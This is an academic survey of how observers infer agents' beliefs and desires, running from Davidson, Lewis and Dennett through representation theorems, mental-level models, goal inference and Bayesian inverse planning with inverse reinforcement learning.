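Suppose the woman with the umbrella looks up at the clouds and says something in a language the man across the street has never heard. He could guess what her words meant if he knew that she expected rain, and he would know what she believed if he knew what her words meant and took her to be sincere, but he knows neither her belief nor her meaning. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter in this position has to work out the speaker's meanings and some of her beliefs together, because the evidence can't include detailed information about what she believes or intends.

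Davidson thought an observer could tell that a speaker holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. If the speaker holds a sentence true when it is raining nearby and false when it isn't, the observer can suppose that it means "it is raining". This assumes that the speaker is usually right about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the observer should extend this assumption to the speaker's other beliefs, and choose meanings so that as many as possible of the sentences she holds true are in fact true.

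In later work Davidson added an earlier stage, which *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) describes. The observer offers the speaker choices between sentences to find out which she would rather have true. From the pattern of her preferences, he identifies an expression that means "not both" and uses it to define "not", "and" and "or". (For example, "not both X and X" means "not X".) He then applies Jeffrey's decision theory to derive her credences, from which he learns which sentences she holds true. After that, he uses charity to give the sentences meanings. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it unclear how the observer could tell whether the speaker picked a sentence because she wanted it to be true or because she believed it.

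The observer relies on a prescriptive norm at both stages. He first assumes that the agent's preferences are coherent in the way Jeffrey's theory requires, and then that her beliefs are mostly true. Davidson thought that satisfying these assumptions was part of what it is to have beliefs. On this view, if we could not interpret a creature as having largely consistent and true beliefs, we would have no reason to say that it had any.

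### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asks what he believes and wants. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* sets out the two main principles. Under the Rationalisation Principle, the ascribed beliefs and desires should give Karl good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done. Under Lewis's Principle of Charity, the ascribed beliefs and desires should be those Karl ought to have. Lewis suggested that the same method of learning should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his, and that the same set of basic values should do this for desires.

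So Lewis's observer borrows the rule of maximising expected utility, something close to conditionalization, and a standard for reasonable starting credences and basic desires.

Lewis later reorganised these ideas into principles of fit and principles of humanity. In a simplified version of fit, an observer may ascribe credences P and utilities U to a person only if, whatever evidence e the person received next, they would maximise expected utility relative to P(· | e) and U. The condition also covers evidence the person never receives. In Elliott's example, even if the circus never comes to town, part of what makes it true that Karl fears clowns is that he would run if he saw red noses and silly shoes.

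Many ascriptions can fit equally well, and the principles of humanity are meant to help us choose between them. They create a presumption against strange basic desires, such as a craving for a saucer of mud, against strange starting credences, and against beliefs and desires with gerrymandered contents. In the door game, no choice Carol made could show whether she started at even odds, or was 80 per cent sure of door A but cared four times as much about outcomes when the prize was behind B. The second ascription gives her a desire that makes little sense in a game show, so the principles support the first.

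Humanity doesn't help with Carol and Ruth, because both women's numbers are reasonable. Fit can separate them if the possible evidence includes an announcement of the coin toss that distinguished them in the last section.

Elliott stresses that Lewis did not want the observer to interpret Karl as being as rational as possible, although many philosophers have read him that way. Lewis took the standards of rationality from folk psychology, the largely unspoken theory that people use to understand one another, which allows for mistakes. Suppose the woman leaves her umbrella at home despite an alarming forecast. Lewis's observer can conclude that she forgot it, whereas an observer who insisted on treating her as fully rational might conclude that she wanted to get soaked.

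### Dennett's procedure

Daniel Dennett's observer starts from the agent's situation and uses its behaviour to check the result. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, quotes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
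4. Predict that it will act to further those goals in the light of those beliefs.

The woman can see the dark cloud, so she ought to expect rain. Someone setting out on a long walk ought to want to stay dry. The man therefore predicts that she will take an umbrella, and if she doesn't, he has to revise something. Every step after observing that she can see the cloud uses a prescriptive norm. Dennett contrasted this with a projective approach, in which the observer ascribes what he would believe and want in the agent's place. An observer who loves walking in the rain would make a different prediction using that approach.

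Jago largely accepts Dennett's motivation but argues that the procedure ascribes too many beliefs. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so the observer should expect full marks in the exam from any first-year student who knows the rules of logic and wants to pass. The observer should also expect anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem. Dennett's answer was to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require.

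But the observer needs to know what depth to choose. Jago considers a measure, based on work by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, of how deeply a sentence nests expressions such as "every" and "some". The observer would assume that an agent reasons perfectly up to a certain depth and can make mistakes beyond it. The measure fails for sentences that contain no such expressions, because the observer would have to assume that the agent believes all their consequences, however hard they are to derive. No single depth would suit a real person either. A mathematician who has spent months on one theorem can follow much harder reasoning about it than about a neighbouring field.

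Roughly, Jago prefers to ascribe only what an agent could work out within limits of time and memory. That is more realistic, but the observer must then also discover those limits. If a student gets a question wrong, she may have lacked a belief she needed, or she may have had it but not had time to use it.

### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

None of this guarantees that the observer will end up with a single ascription. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson examine what they consider the best argument that he can reach one, which relies on representation theorems. Their interpreter knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla, but nothing about her mind or language. They assume that there is a fact about what she believes and set the interpreter two conditions. The physical facts and his principles must together rule out every incorrect ascription, and he must not rely on any belief,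 desire or meaning that he hasn't derived from them.

A theorem that derives credences from preferences seems to be what an interpreter needs, if he can infer the agent's preferences from her behaviour. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing such theorem fails in at least one of three ways.

Some theorems leave Karla's beliefs underdetermined. Under the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem, as the example of the student waiting for an exam result showed, the same preferences can fit credence functions that disagree about which of two things is more likely. Karla may be more confident that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career than that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, but the interpreter can't rule out the reverse. For Davidson, the problem also affects the interpretation of her language. Suppose she holds a sentence true when her credence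 in it is above 0.5. If one credence function gives two of her sentences 0.6 and 0.4, and another that fits equally well gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the interpreter doesn't know which sentence to interpret as true under the principle of charity. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add Wlodek Rabinowicz's point that the theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences.

Other theorems don't apply to ordinary people. Savage's theorem gives unique credences, but only if, for every outcome, there is an act that leads to it in every state of the world. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. If Karla gives some credence to a meteorite killing everyone soon, one of her acts must have the same outcome whether that happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No one could perform such an act,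 and no sensible person would think they could. If having beliefs required having preferences about such acts, hardly anyone would have beliefs.

The remaining theorems require information that the interpreter can't get. Joyce added judgements of probability to Jeffrey's framework, but these are among the beliefs the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley made the credences unique by adding preferences among conditionals instead. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An observer can offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice he offers her can reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

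They doubt that any theorem will succeed, though they don't claim to have shown that none could. Conditions weak enough for every believer to meet determine only the products of credences and utilities. The conditions proposed so far for separating credences from utilities are either too demanding or need information about the agent's mind.

The best reply, which Elliott gives on Lewis's behalf, is that Lewis never relied on the theorems. Many of the theorems' conditions serve to make the proof work or the numbers unique, and someone can maximise expected utility without meeting them. For instance, Jeffrey's theory can apply to an agent with preferences among a small number of propositions, although the theorem requires infinitely many. Lewis also did not think that preferences alone determine beliefs. He used the agent's evidence, how beliefs change in response to it, and the principles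 of humanity as well.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson had anticipated part of this, arguing that charity can't help at the start because to apply it the interpreter must already know what evidence Karla has and what she believed before she got it. Elliott answers that the interpreter can look for an assignment of experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions that fits as a whole, much as one solves several equations together when none can be solved alone. The physical facts limit the options, since experiences have typical causes in the world and intentions have typical effects on the body.

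Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, is at least as sceptical of the theorems as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are. Elliott argues that choices don't even reveal the preferences from which the theorems start. Suppose the woman would normally neither sing in the street nor lie down in it, and an observer wants to know which she would rather do. The observer has to ask what she would choose if those were her only options. But if she learned that they were, she would have to believe that something very odd had happened, which might change her preferences.

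Elliott's reply shows that Lewis's theory doesn't depend on the theorems, but it doesn't show that Lewis's principles single out one ascription. Lewis conjectured that at most one ascription could perfectly satisfy both of his 1974 principles, but he offered no proof, and he only sketched the principles of humanity. He said that if several ascriptions tie for best, it is indeterminate which is true. That is plausible if Karla's opinions are vague, but much less so if she is definitely more confident about Copenhagen. In that case, Lewis would have said that some constraint was still missing. The trilemma is a bigger problem for Davidson, because he did use Jeffrey's theorem to find out which sentences a speaker holds true, and he can't apply charity until he knows that.

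### What a successful ascription says about the agent

Suppose an observer has found the best ascription by whichever of these principles he prefers. Philosophers disagree about what would make it true.

Interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it. Dennett counted any system whose behaviour we can predict well with his procedure as a believer in the fullest sense. Realists about inner states hold that beliefs and desires are states inside the agent that cause its behaviour, so even the best ascription could be false.

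Elliott quotes Lewis describing himself as a "robust realist", although many authors call Lewis an interpretivist. In Lewis's mature view, a state counts as a certain belief because of its typical causes and effects in creatures of the same kind. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl alone did not include that belief, because he would be in the state that has the causes and effects of that belief in most other people.

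On a third view, an observer may describe a system as if it had beliefs whenever doing so is useful. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat, namely that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He considered such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. A thermostat can be explained without beliefs, but McCarthy chose it because its structure is simple and known. He thought ascription most useful for systems whose structure we know very incompletely.

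Allen Newell, another computer scientist, proposed a similar description in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). An observer describes a system by its goals, its possible actions and its knowledge. The observer assumes that if the system knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. The system's knowledge is whatever the observer has to ascribe to it for this rule to produce its behaviour. The description leaves open how the system stores or processes what it knows. But Newell thought the knowledge level was a real level of organisation in computer systems, so the "as if" label only partly fits his view.

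Simple devices are awkward for interpretivists because it is easy to predict their behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, consider the objection that even a thermometer would then have beliefs and desires. They report that interpretivists such as Dennett require the ascription to explain the system better than a description of it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test, as does the jammed lock from the last section, which was uniquely optimal for a goal invented to suit it.

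The philosopher Ned Block devised a harder case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line. The judge could not tell the machine from an intelligent person. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

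An interpretivist who counts only behaviour has to say that the machine believes what its replies suggest. They could avoid this by adding a condition on its inner workings, but that gives up part of the view. They could also dismiss the example as impossible. Even with only 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 50 turns, the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a claim about what belief is should hold even for machines that nobody could build. On the "as if" view, a judge who can't see the table may find it useful to ascribe beliefs to the machine, and there is no further question about whether it really has them.

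A realist can deny that the machine has beliefs if beliefs must be separate inner states, each with its own effects. It is less clear whether Lewis's version rules the machine out, because Lewis took an agent's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit. The machine's place in its table is also a total state, which changes with each remark and causes the next reply. A defender of Lewis therefore needs some other reason to deny that the machine has beliefs.

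A perfect actor raises the opposite problem. He is in severe pain but never winces, avoids nothing, and says he feels fine. Hilary Putnam imagined whole communities of such people in *Brains and Behavior* (1963). An observer who relies on behaviour alone will conclude that the actor is not in pain. The example also stipulates that his wish to hide the pain never shows, even when he thinks he is alone, so an interpretivist cannot appeal to signs of that wish.

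Lewis discussed a man too paralysed to show pain. As Elliott explains, Lewis held that the man is in pain because he is in the state that typically plays the role of pain in humans. The same answer works for a single actor. It is weaker for Putnam's communities, where nobody winces, though injury would still cause the state, and the state would still cause a wish for it to stop. An observer would need evidence about what happens inside these people to discover either fact. The actor seems a better argument for realism than the lookup table, because people do hide pain, and most of us think they still feel it.

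These views also differ on language models, which are programs that generate text, and the agents built from them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that combine a language model with a program for storing observations, goals and plans as sentences. In their main example, from 2023, an agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, and used their suggestions in its plans. They argue that interpretivists should say it had beliefs and desires, since an observer could hardly explain its conversations without citing the goal. Philosophers who identify beliefs with dispositions to act and reason should say the same. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, and on that view an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure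 in it, an agent that can't feel pleasure has no desires. A realist can point to the sentence that records the agent's goal, because the program passes it to the model when the agent plans. For a language model without such stored sentences, a realist would have to look for the corresponding states inside the network.

### The same dispute in economics

Some economists hold that beliefs and preferences are only ways of describing choices. In 2008 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". They argued that economists should test theories only against people's choices, treat two theories as equivalent if they predict the same choices, and ideally represent people as maximising something.

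Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, object to all three claims. What a science may use as evidence isn't fixed in advance. Physicists found ways to detect particles that were once purely theoretical, and economists could use verbal reports or physiological measurements. A theory can also be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Finally, whether people maximise anything is a question for research. Herbert Simon, for example, proposed that people look for an option that is good enough.

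An economist can therefore accept only choices as evidence and still believe that they are evidence of something else. Dietrich and List distinguish this modest form of revealed preference theory from a radical one, which denies that economic theories describe anything real beyond choices. Their argument against the radical form has three premises:

1. The best economic theories of decision all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs.
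2. In a normal science, researchers should provisionally treat as real whatever their best theories are committed to, as physicists do with electrons, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Economists should therefore provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real mental states. A behaviourist is most likely to reject the second premise and say, in line with Thoma's behavioural reading, that a utility function can summarise choices without representing anything in the chooser. There are also independent reasons to doubt expected utility theory, including the Allais paradox. These doubts weaken the case for treating any particular set of credences and utilities as real, but they do little harm to the general conclusion, since rival theories also contain preferences and beliefs. Dietrich and List allow that a theory may represent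 mental states in a simplified form.

Dietrich and List use an example from Amartya Sen to show that the dispute matters in practice. A dinner guest who can choose a large, a medium or a small apple takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, but the guest isn't confused. He may be following a rule of politeness, he may want his hosts to think well of him, or he may prefer not to have the largest apple on offer. An economist who treats these explanations as equivalent has no reason to investigate further. Dietrich and List would ask the guest, or observe him in new situations. If he took the large apple when nobody could find out, that would count against the rule of politeness. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this test, because it uses another choice, but not a distinction that rested only on the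 guest's honest account of his reasons.

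## Finding the beliefs and goals consistent with observed actions

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz turned ascription into a search that a computer can carry out. The observer starts with assumptions about what an agent wants and how it chooses, then looks for beliefs under which its observed actions would have been its best ones. In *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, they follow McCarthy and Newell in treating the beliefs as a useful description.

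### The parts of the model

In one example, a robot has to find a can that is at A, B or C. The robot can recognise the can from 2 metres away.

The robot's *local state* is the information it has at a given moment, which is its position and whether it has seen the can. A *possible world* specifies the local state and the state of the environment, which here is the can's position. At the start, three possible worlds are compatible with the robot's local state, one for each position of the can. The robot knows whatever is true in all three, so it knows its own position but not the can's.

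For each local state, a *belief assignment* selects the compatible worlds that the agent considers plausible, and it must select at least one. If it selects only the world in which the can is at A, the observer describes the robot as believing the can is at A, and this belief may be false. Like accepted sentences, these beliefs do not come in degrees.

The *utility function* assigns a number to each possible future. The robot's utility is 30 − x, where x is the distance in metres it travels to reach the can.

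To evaluate a policy, the agent lists the utility the policy would produce in each plausible world. Suppose the robot considers A and B the only plausible locations for the can. A is about 11 metres away, and B is about 4 metres from A. The policy of going to A first, then to B if necessary, gives a utility of 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B. The list doesn't include the utility if the can is at C.

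The agent uses a *decision criterion* to compare these lists. Under maximin, it chooses the policy whose worst outcome is best, so going to A first scores 15. Under the principle of indifference, it chooses the policy with the highest average outcome, so going to A first scores 17.

The *agency hypothesis* connects these parts. It is the observer's assumption that the agent is rational, meaning that in every local state it follows a policy that its decision criterion ranks at least as high as any other. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend it for machines by arguing that designers usually build them for a purpose and with certain assumptions in mind. Faulty machines are a problem for this defence. If a jammed wheel pulled the robot to the left, the observer might explain its path by a belief about the can.

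### What the robot's path reveals

The observer sees the robot set off towards the gap between A and B. He assumes it uses maximin and asks which sets of plausible positions would make this path the best.

If the robot considered only one position plausible, it would head straight there. If it considered B and C plausible, it would head further to the right. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that if it considered all three plausible, a path along the middle would be better. They conclude that the robot considers A and B plausible and has ruled out C. They do not discuss the possibility that it considers only A and C plausible, which a complete search would also have to exclude.

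The path makes sense for a robot that is deciding between A and B. The point midway between them is 2 metres from each, close enough for the robot to see which one holds the can. The direct route to that point is shorter than the 13 metres it would take to go 11 metres to A and then 2 metres towards B. With the last 2 metres to the can, the robot travels less than 15 metres whether the can is at A or B, so its utility is above 15. Going to A first has a worst-case utility of exactly 15.

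The observer can now predict that the robot will keep going until it can see whether the can is at A or B. If the robot sees the can at B, the observer concludes that it now believes the can is at B and predicts that it will turn right.

### How the decision criterion affects the ascribed belief

Brafman and Tennenholtz say that the observer would reach the same conclusion about the robot if he assumed the principle of indifference. In other cases the decision criterion matters. *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an example with four acts and two states of the world, in which each of four criteria selects a different act.

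| | Utility in state s | Utility in state t | Criterion that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 60 | 10 | minimax regret |
| Act 2 | 40 | 20 | competitive ratio |
| Act 3 | 30 | 21 | maximin |
| Act 4 | 70 | 1 | maximax |

Under maximax, the agent chooses the act with the best possible outcome. Under minimax regret, it calculates how much utility each act loses in each state compared with the best act for that state, and chooses the act whose largest loss is smallest. This is act 1, which loses 10 in state s and 11 in state t, because every other act could lose more than 11. The competitive ratio divides the best act's utility by the given act's utility instead of subtracting. The agent then chooses act 2, whose ratios are 70/40 and 21/20, because the larger ratio, 1.75, is lower than the largest ratio for any other act.

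Suppose the observer knows these utilities, sees which act the agent chooses, and wants to know which states the agent considers plausible. The answer depends on which decision criterion the observer assumes the agent uses.

| Act chosen | Maximin | Minimax regret | Competitive ratio | Maximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | no belief fits | both states | no belief fits | no belief fits |
| Act 2 | no belief fits | no belief fits | both states | no belief fits |
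| Act 3 | t alone, or both | t alone | t alone | t alone |
| Act 4 | s alone | s alone | s alone | s alone, or both |

If the agent chooses act 4, an observer who assumes maximin concludes that it has ruled out state t. An observer who assumes maximax can't tell whether the agent has ruled out t or is simply optimistic. If the agent chooses act 1, an observer who assumes maximin can't explain the choice, although the agent may be sensibly limiting its regret.

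### Preferring the belief that assumes least

When several beliefs fit, Brafman and Tennenholtz prefer the one that makes the fewest assumptions, which they call the most general belief assignment. The observer assumes that the agent considers as many worlds plausible as its behaviour allows. If a maximin agent chooses act 3, for example, the observer ascribes to it the belief that either state may be the real one.

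If any set of worlds fits a maximin agent's observed actions, there is a single largest set that fits. An act that has the best worst case over each of two sets of worlds also has the best worst case over their union, so the observer can find the largest set by merging all the sets that fit.

Their algorithm starts with every possible world and finds the largest set of worlds that would make the agent's policy best at the start. It then checks the later local states the agent could reach. If the resulting beliefs don't explain the agent's action in one of those states, the algorithm removes the worlds responsible and repeats.

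The most general ascription can still be wrong. For example, an agent that chose act 3 may have been certain of state t, and the observer would then have underestimated how much it believed.

### Which agents the model fits

The observer could infer the robot's beliefs from its path only because the observer already knew its utilities. If finding the can at C were worth 100 more to the robot than finding it at A or B, the worst case would never occur at C. A robot using maximin would then take the same path even if it considered all three positions plausible.

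Brafman and Tennenholtz state the general result but leave the proof to a longer version. A maximin agent that ignores no worlds could, with different utilities, act exactly like one that ignores some worlds as implausible. They also show that any policy consistent with maximin under some utilities is consistent with minimax regret and the competitive ratio under other utilities. An observer who is free to assign the agent any utilities therefore can't determine which worlds it has ruled out or which of these three criteria it uses.

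Some policies still don't fit maximin with any utilities. McGregor and colleagues' test environments, by contrast, can make any deterministic policy optimal. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory* (1996), identify the main condition a policy must meet to fit maximin, closure under unions. If an agent performs the same act when it knows only that the world is in set U and when it knows only that the world is in set W, it must also perform that act when it knows only that the world is in U or W. If the agent always has the same two acts to choose from and is never indifferent between them, every policy that meets this condition fits maximin. With more acts, the policy must also meet a condition resembling transitivity.

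They illustrate closure with Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other chocolate. He will eat an unmarked bar if he knows only that it is Swiss or American, or only that it is Swiss or French. Closure requires him to eat it if he knows only that it is Swiss, American or French. But he could have good reason to refuse. Suppose Swiss chocolate is worth 3 to him, other chocolate −2 and no chocolate 0, and he thinks the countries equally likely. Eating the bar has an expected utility of 0.5 with two possible countries, but about −0.33 with three. An observer who assumed maximin could not explain these choices with any beliefs or utilities.

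Brafman and Tennenholtz state exactly when an observer who knows a maximin agent's utilities can ascribe beliefs to it. For example, a woman might have the following utilities for wearing a sweater.

| | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| No sweater | 1 | 5 | 4 |

She knows only that the day will be cold or hot. If she took both possibilities seriously and followed maximin, she would leave the sweater at home, because overheating is worse for her than being cold. If she wears it, the observer infers that she considers a cold day more plausible than a hot one.

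The first condition is that such comparisons must not form a circle. For instance, her other choices must not imply that she considers hot more plausible than mild, and mild more plausible than cold. The second condition applies when she prefers one act to another and many states are possible. Among the most plausible of those states, the observer finds the one in which the rejected act does worst. She must have the same preference when only two states are possible, that one and any other of the most plausible states. As long as no two of her utilities are equal, the observer can ascribe beliefs of this kind to her if and only if she meets both conditions.

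These conditions extended earlier work by Brafman and Tennenholtz. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked when we can treat an entity as having beliefs, and answered in part by characterising a class of "goal-seeking" agents. Their theorem applied only to utilities of 0 and 1. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (1997), they characterise a class of goal-seeking agents that an observer can model with beliefs, preferences and a decision strategy. They also propose two criteria for choosing between models consistent with the agent's behaviour, and give conditions under which these criteria select a single model.

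### Inferring goals from an unfinished plan

The observer knew that the robot wanted the can. In Lang's *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions* (2004), the observer doesn't know the agent's goal and has seen only part of its plan. Lang still assumes that the agent follows one of its best plans, but simplifies the model. Each state of the world either achieves the goal or doesn't, and the agent at first knows everything about its surroundings. The observer looks for every goal for which the agent's actions so far could be the start of a best plan.

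Lang's example is a map of nine places. A connects to B, C, D and F. C also connects to D and E, and D to G. G connects to E and I, F to H, and H to I. The agent starts at A and wants to reach one particular place.

Suppose the observer assumes the agent always takes a shortest route. If the agent moves from A to D, it may be going to D, G or I. It isn't going to C or E, because it could have reached C directly and E through C. If it then moves from D to C, no goal is consistent with both moves. The agent could have gone straight to C, and no shortest route from A to anywhere else goes through D and then C.

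A looser standard requires only that no moves can be deleted from a route without preventing the agent from reaching its goal. By this standard, E and H are also possible goals after the move from A to D. For example, A–D–G–E is longer than A–C–E, but none of its moves can be deleted.

When the agent goes on to C, the result depends on how the observer applies the looser standard. If he judges the route as a whole, he still finds no goal, because A–D–C–E includes an unnecessary visit to D. If he judges each move given the moves before it, E remains possible, because the agent could reasonably go to D intending to reach E through G, and once at D could reasonably go through C instead. If he judges only the last move, both C and E are possible, even if he requires shortest routes.

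Lang gives three reasons for using the looser standard. The agent may not care how long its route is, it may prefer short routes but fail to find them, or the moves may have costs that the observer doesn't know. The observer would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

The observer must also decide whether the agent can change its mind on the way. Suppose he knows that the agent wants to reach E and sees it go to F. If it can reconsider and prefers short routes, he should expect it to turn back to A. If it never reconsiders, its move to F is inconsistent with the shortest-route standard. Under the looser standard, it must have planned to take the longer route, so he should expect it to continue to H.

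An observer who accepted any route that reaches the goal would always have an explanation. On this map, though, he would learn almost nothing, because the agent can reach every other place from wherever it is. Lang briefly suggests ranking goals instead. For each goal, the observer divides the length of the shortest route that begins with the agent's moves so far by the length of the shortest route from the start. After A–D–C, the ratio is 3/2 for E and 2/1 for C, so E is more plausible.

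Lang then drops the assumption that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. One of his examples can be explained with two lamps. An agent wants the first lamp to be on, but can't check that lamp by itself. It can check whether the second lamp is on or whether both are on, and it can switch either lamp. It first switches the second lamp, which does nothing to achieve its goal.

The agent may have believed that the second lamp was off. That lamp would now be on, so checking whether both are on would reveal whether the first one is. Or the agent may have believed that exactly one lamp was on. Then both would now be on or both would be off, and the same check would reveal which. In either case, the observer should expect the agent to check next whether both lamps are on.

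For simplicity, Lang assumes that an agent's beliefs may be incomplete but are never false. Under that assumption, an observer could not say that the robot had ruled out C if the can was there.

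## Inferring beliefs and desires with probabilities

Lang's observer infers a set of possible goals, and one careless move by the agent can rule them all out. An observer who uses probabilities can allow for careless moves. He gives a prior probability to each combination of beliefs and desires the agent might have, works out how likely the act he saw would be under each combination, and applies Bayes' rule. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning because it reverses a planner's reasoning from beliefs and desires to acts.

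For beliefs b, desires d and an observed act a, the rule is

P(b, d | a) = P(a | b, d) × P(b, d) / P(a)

These probabilities are the observer's credences about the agent, whose beliefs b may themselves consist of credences about the world. P(b, d) is the prior, and dividing by P(a) makes the results sum to 1. P(a | b, d) is the choice model, which expresses the observer's rationality assumption as probabilities. The observer conditionalizes on the action he saw, following the same rule that most prescriptive theorists recommend to the agent.

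If the choice model said that agents always maximise expected utility, a single slip would rule out the true combination for good. Most researchers therefore use the softmax rule, under which better acts are more likely but no act is impossible:

P(a | b, d) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ exp(β · EU(a′))

The sum is over all the acts available to the agent. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better act. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best act. At β = 2, the agent is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to choose an act as one whose expected utility is one unit lower.

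### One step of the calculation

The contestant in front of the two doors hears one noise that points to door A, trusts it at 0.85, and walks away. The observer knows she values the prize at 1 and walking away at 0. He thinks it equally likely that she values opening the wrong door at −10 or at −3, and he assumes a softmax strength of 2.

If her feared loss is 10, opening A is worth −0.65 to her, and she walks away with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.3)) = 0.79. If her feared loss is 3, opening A is worth 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40, and she walks away with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)) = 0.31. Opening B is so unattractive in both cases that it doesn't visibly change these probabilities. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the posterior probability that her feared loss is 10 is 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.31), or about 0.72.

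This figure depends heavily on the assumed strength, β. The same act would raise the observer's probability to only 0.56 at β = 0.5, but to 0.89 at β = 5. If he assumed that she never makes mistakes, he would be certain.

So far he has known how much she trusts what she hears. Suppose he also thinks it equally likely that she trusts each hearing at 0.85 or 0.7.

| Trust in a hearing | Feared loss | Value of opening A | Probability of walking away | Posterior |
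|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 10 | −0.65 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 10 | −2.30 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The probability of a loss of 10 is now 0.66 instead of 0.72, because distrust of the hearing is another possible reason for walking away. The two questions are also now linked, so if the observer later learns that she trusts the hearing at 0.85, his probability for the larger loss rises back to 0.72.

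Softmax also lets the observer tell Carol from Ruth, whose probabilities and utilities make the same act best in every situation. At a lead of two, opening the door is worth about 0.67 to Carol and 0.22 to Ruth. With β = 2, Carol opens it 79 per cent of the time and Ruth 61 per cent, so an observer who watches long enough can distinguish them by how often they choose the worse act. This relies heavily on the softmax rule, because he is inferring their beliefs and desires from their mistakes. He also has to assume a value for β or estimate it from the same behaviour, but doubling all of an agent's utilities and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged.

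However long he watches Carol, the observer cannot distinguish between the two state-dependent ascriptions, under one of which she starts out 80 per cent sure of door A. Each act has the same expected utility under both ascriptions, so it is equally likely under both, and the observer's odds between them stay at his prior odds.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

If the observer knows the environment and assumes that the agent knows it too, the observer only has to infer the agent's desires. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, each state has a given reward, and the problem is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the policy or from examples of it.

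Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out algorithms for the problem in 2000, noted that it has a trivial solution. If every state has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Under the softmax rule, this solution explains goal-directed behaviour poorly because it makes all available moves equally likely. Suppose an agent in a maze has nine possible moves at each step and takes ten steps straight towards an exit. If all rewards are zero, each move has probability 1/9, and the whole path has a probability of about one in 3.5 billion. If the agent wants to reach the exit, and each of those moves therefore has probability 1/2, the path has a probability of one in 1,024.

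The rule doesn't exclude every rival explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's contestant who wants to lose but plans perversely is a softmax agent with reversed utilities and a β of −2, and she acts exactly like Carol with a β of 2. Observers exclude her by assuming that β is positive.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) write in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that inferring mental states from behaviour is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning if people's minds are modelled as reinforcement learners. They add that limited information, thinking ability and time restrict people's rationality. Current methods don't properly account for these limits, so in their view these methods cannot fully recover people's mental states.

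### Goals in a maze

Psychologists have used inverse planning mainly as a theory of how ordinary people interpret one another. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested it only on inferences about goals. They assumed that the agent could see all of its surroundings, so its beliefs always matched the facts.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked places, A, B and C. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the dot reached its goal, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be that goal. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the path as far as the last stopping point and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys by the same alien and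 judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

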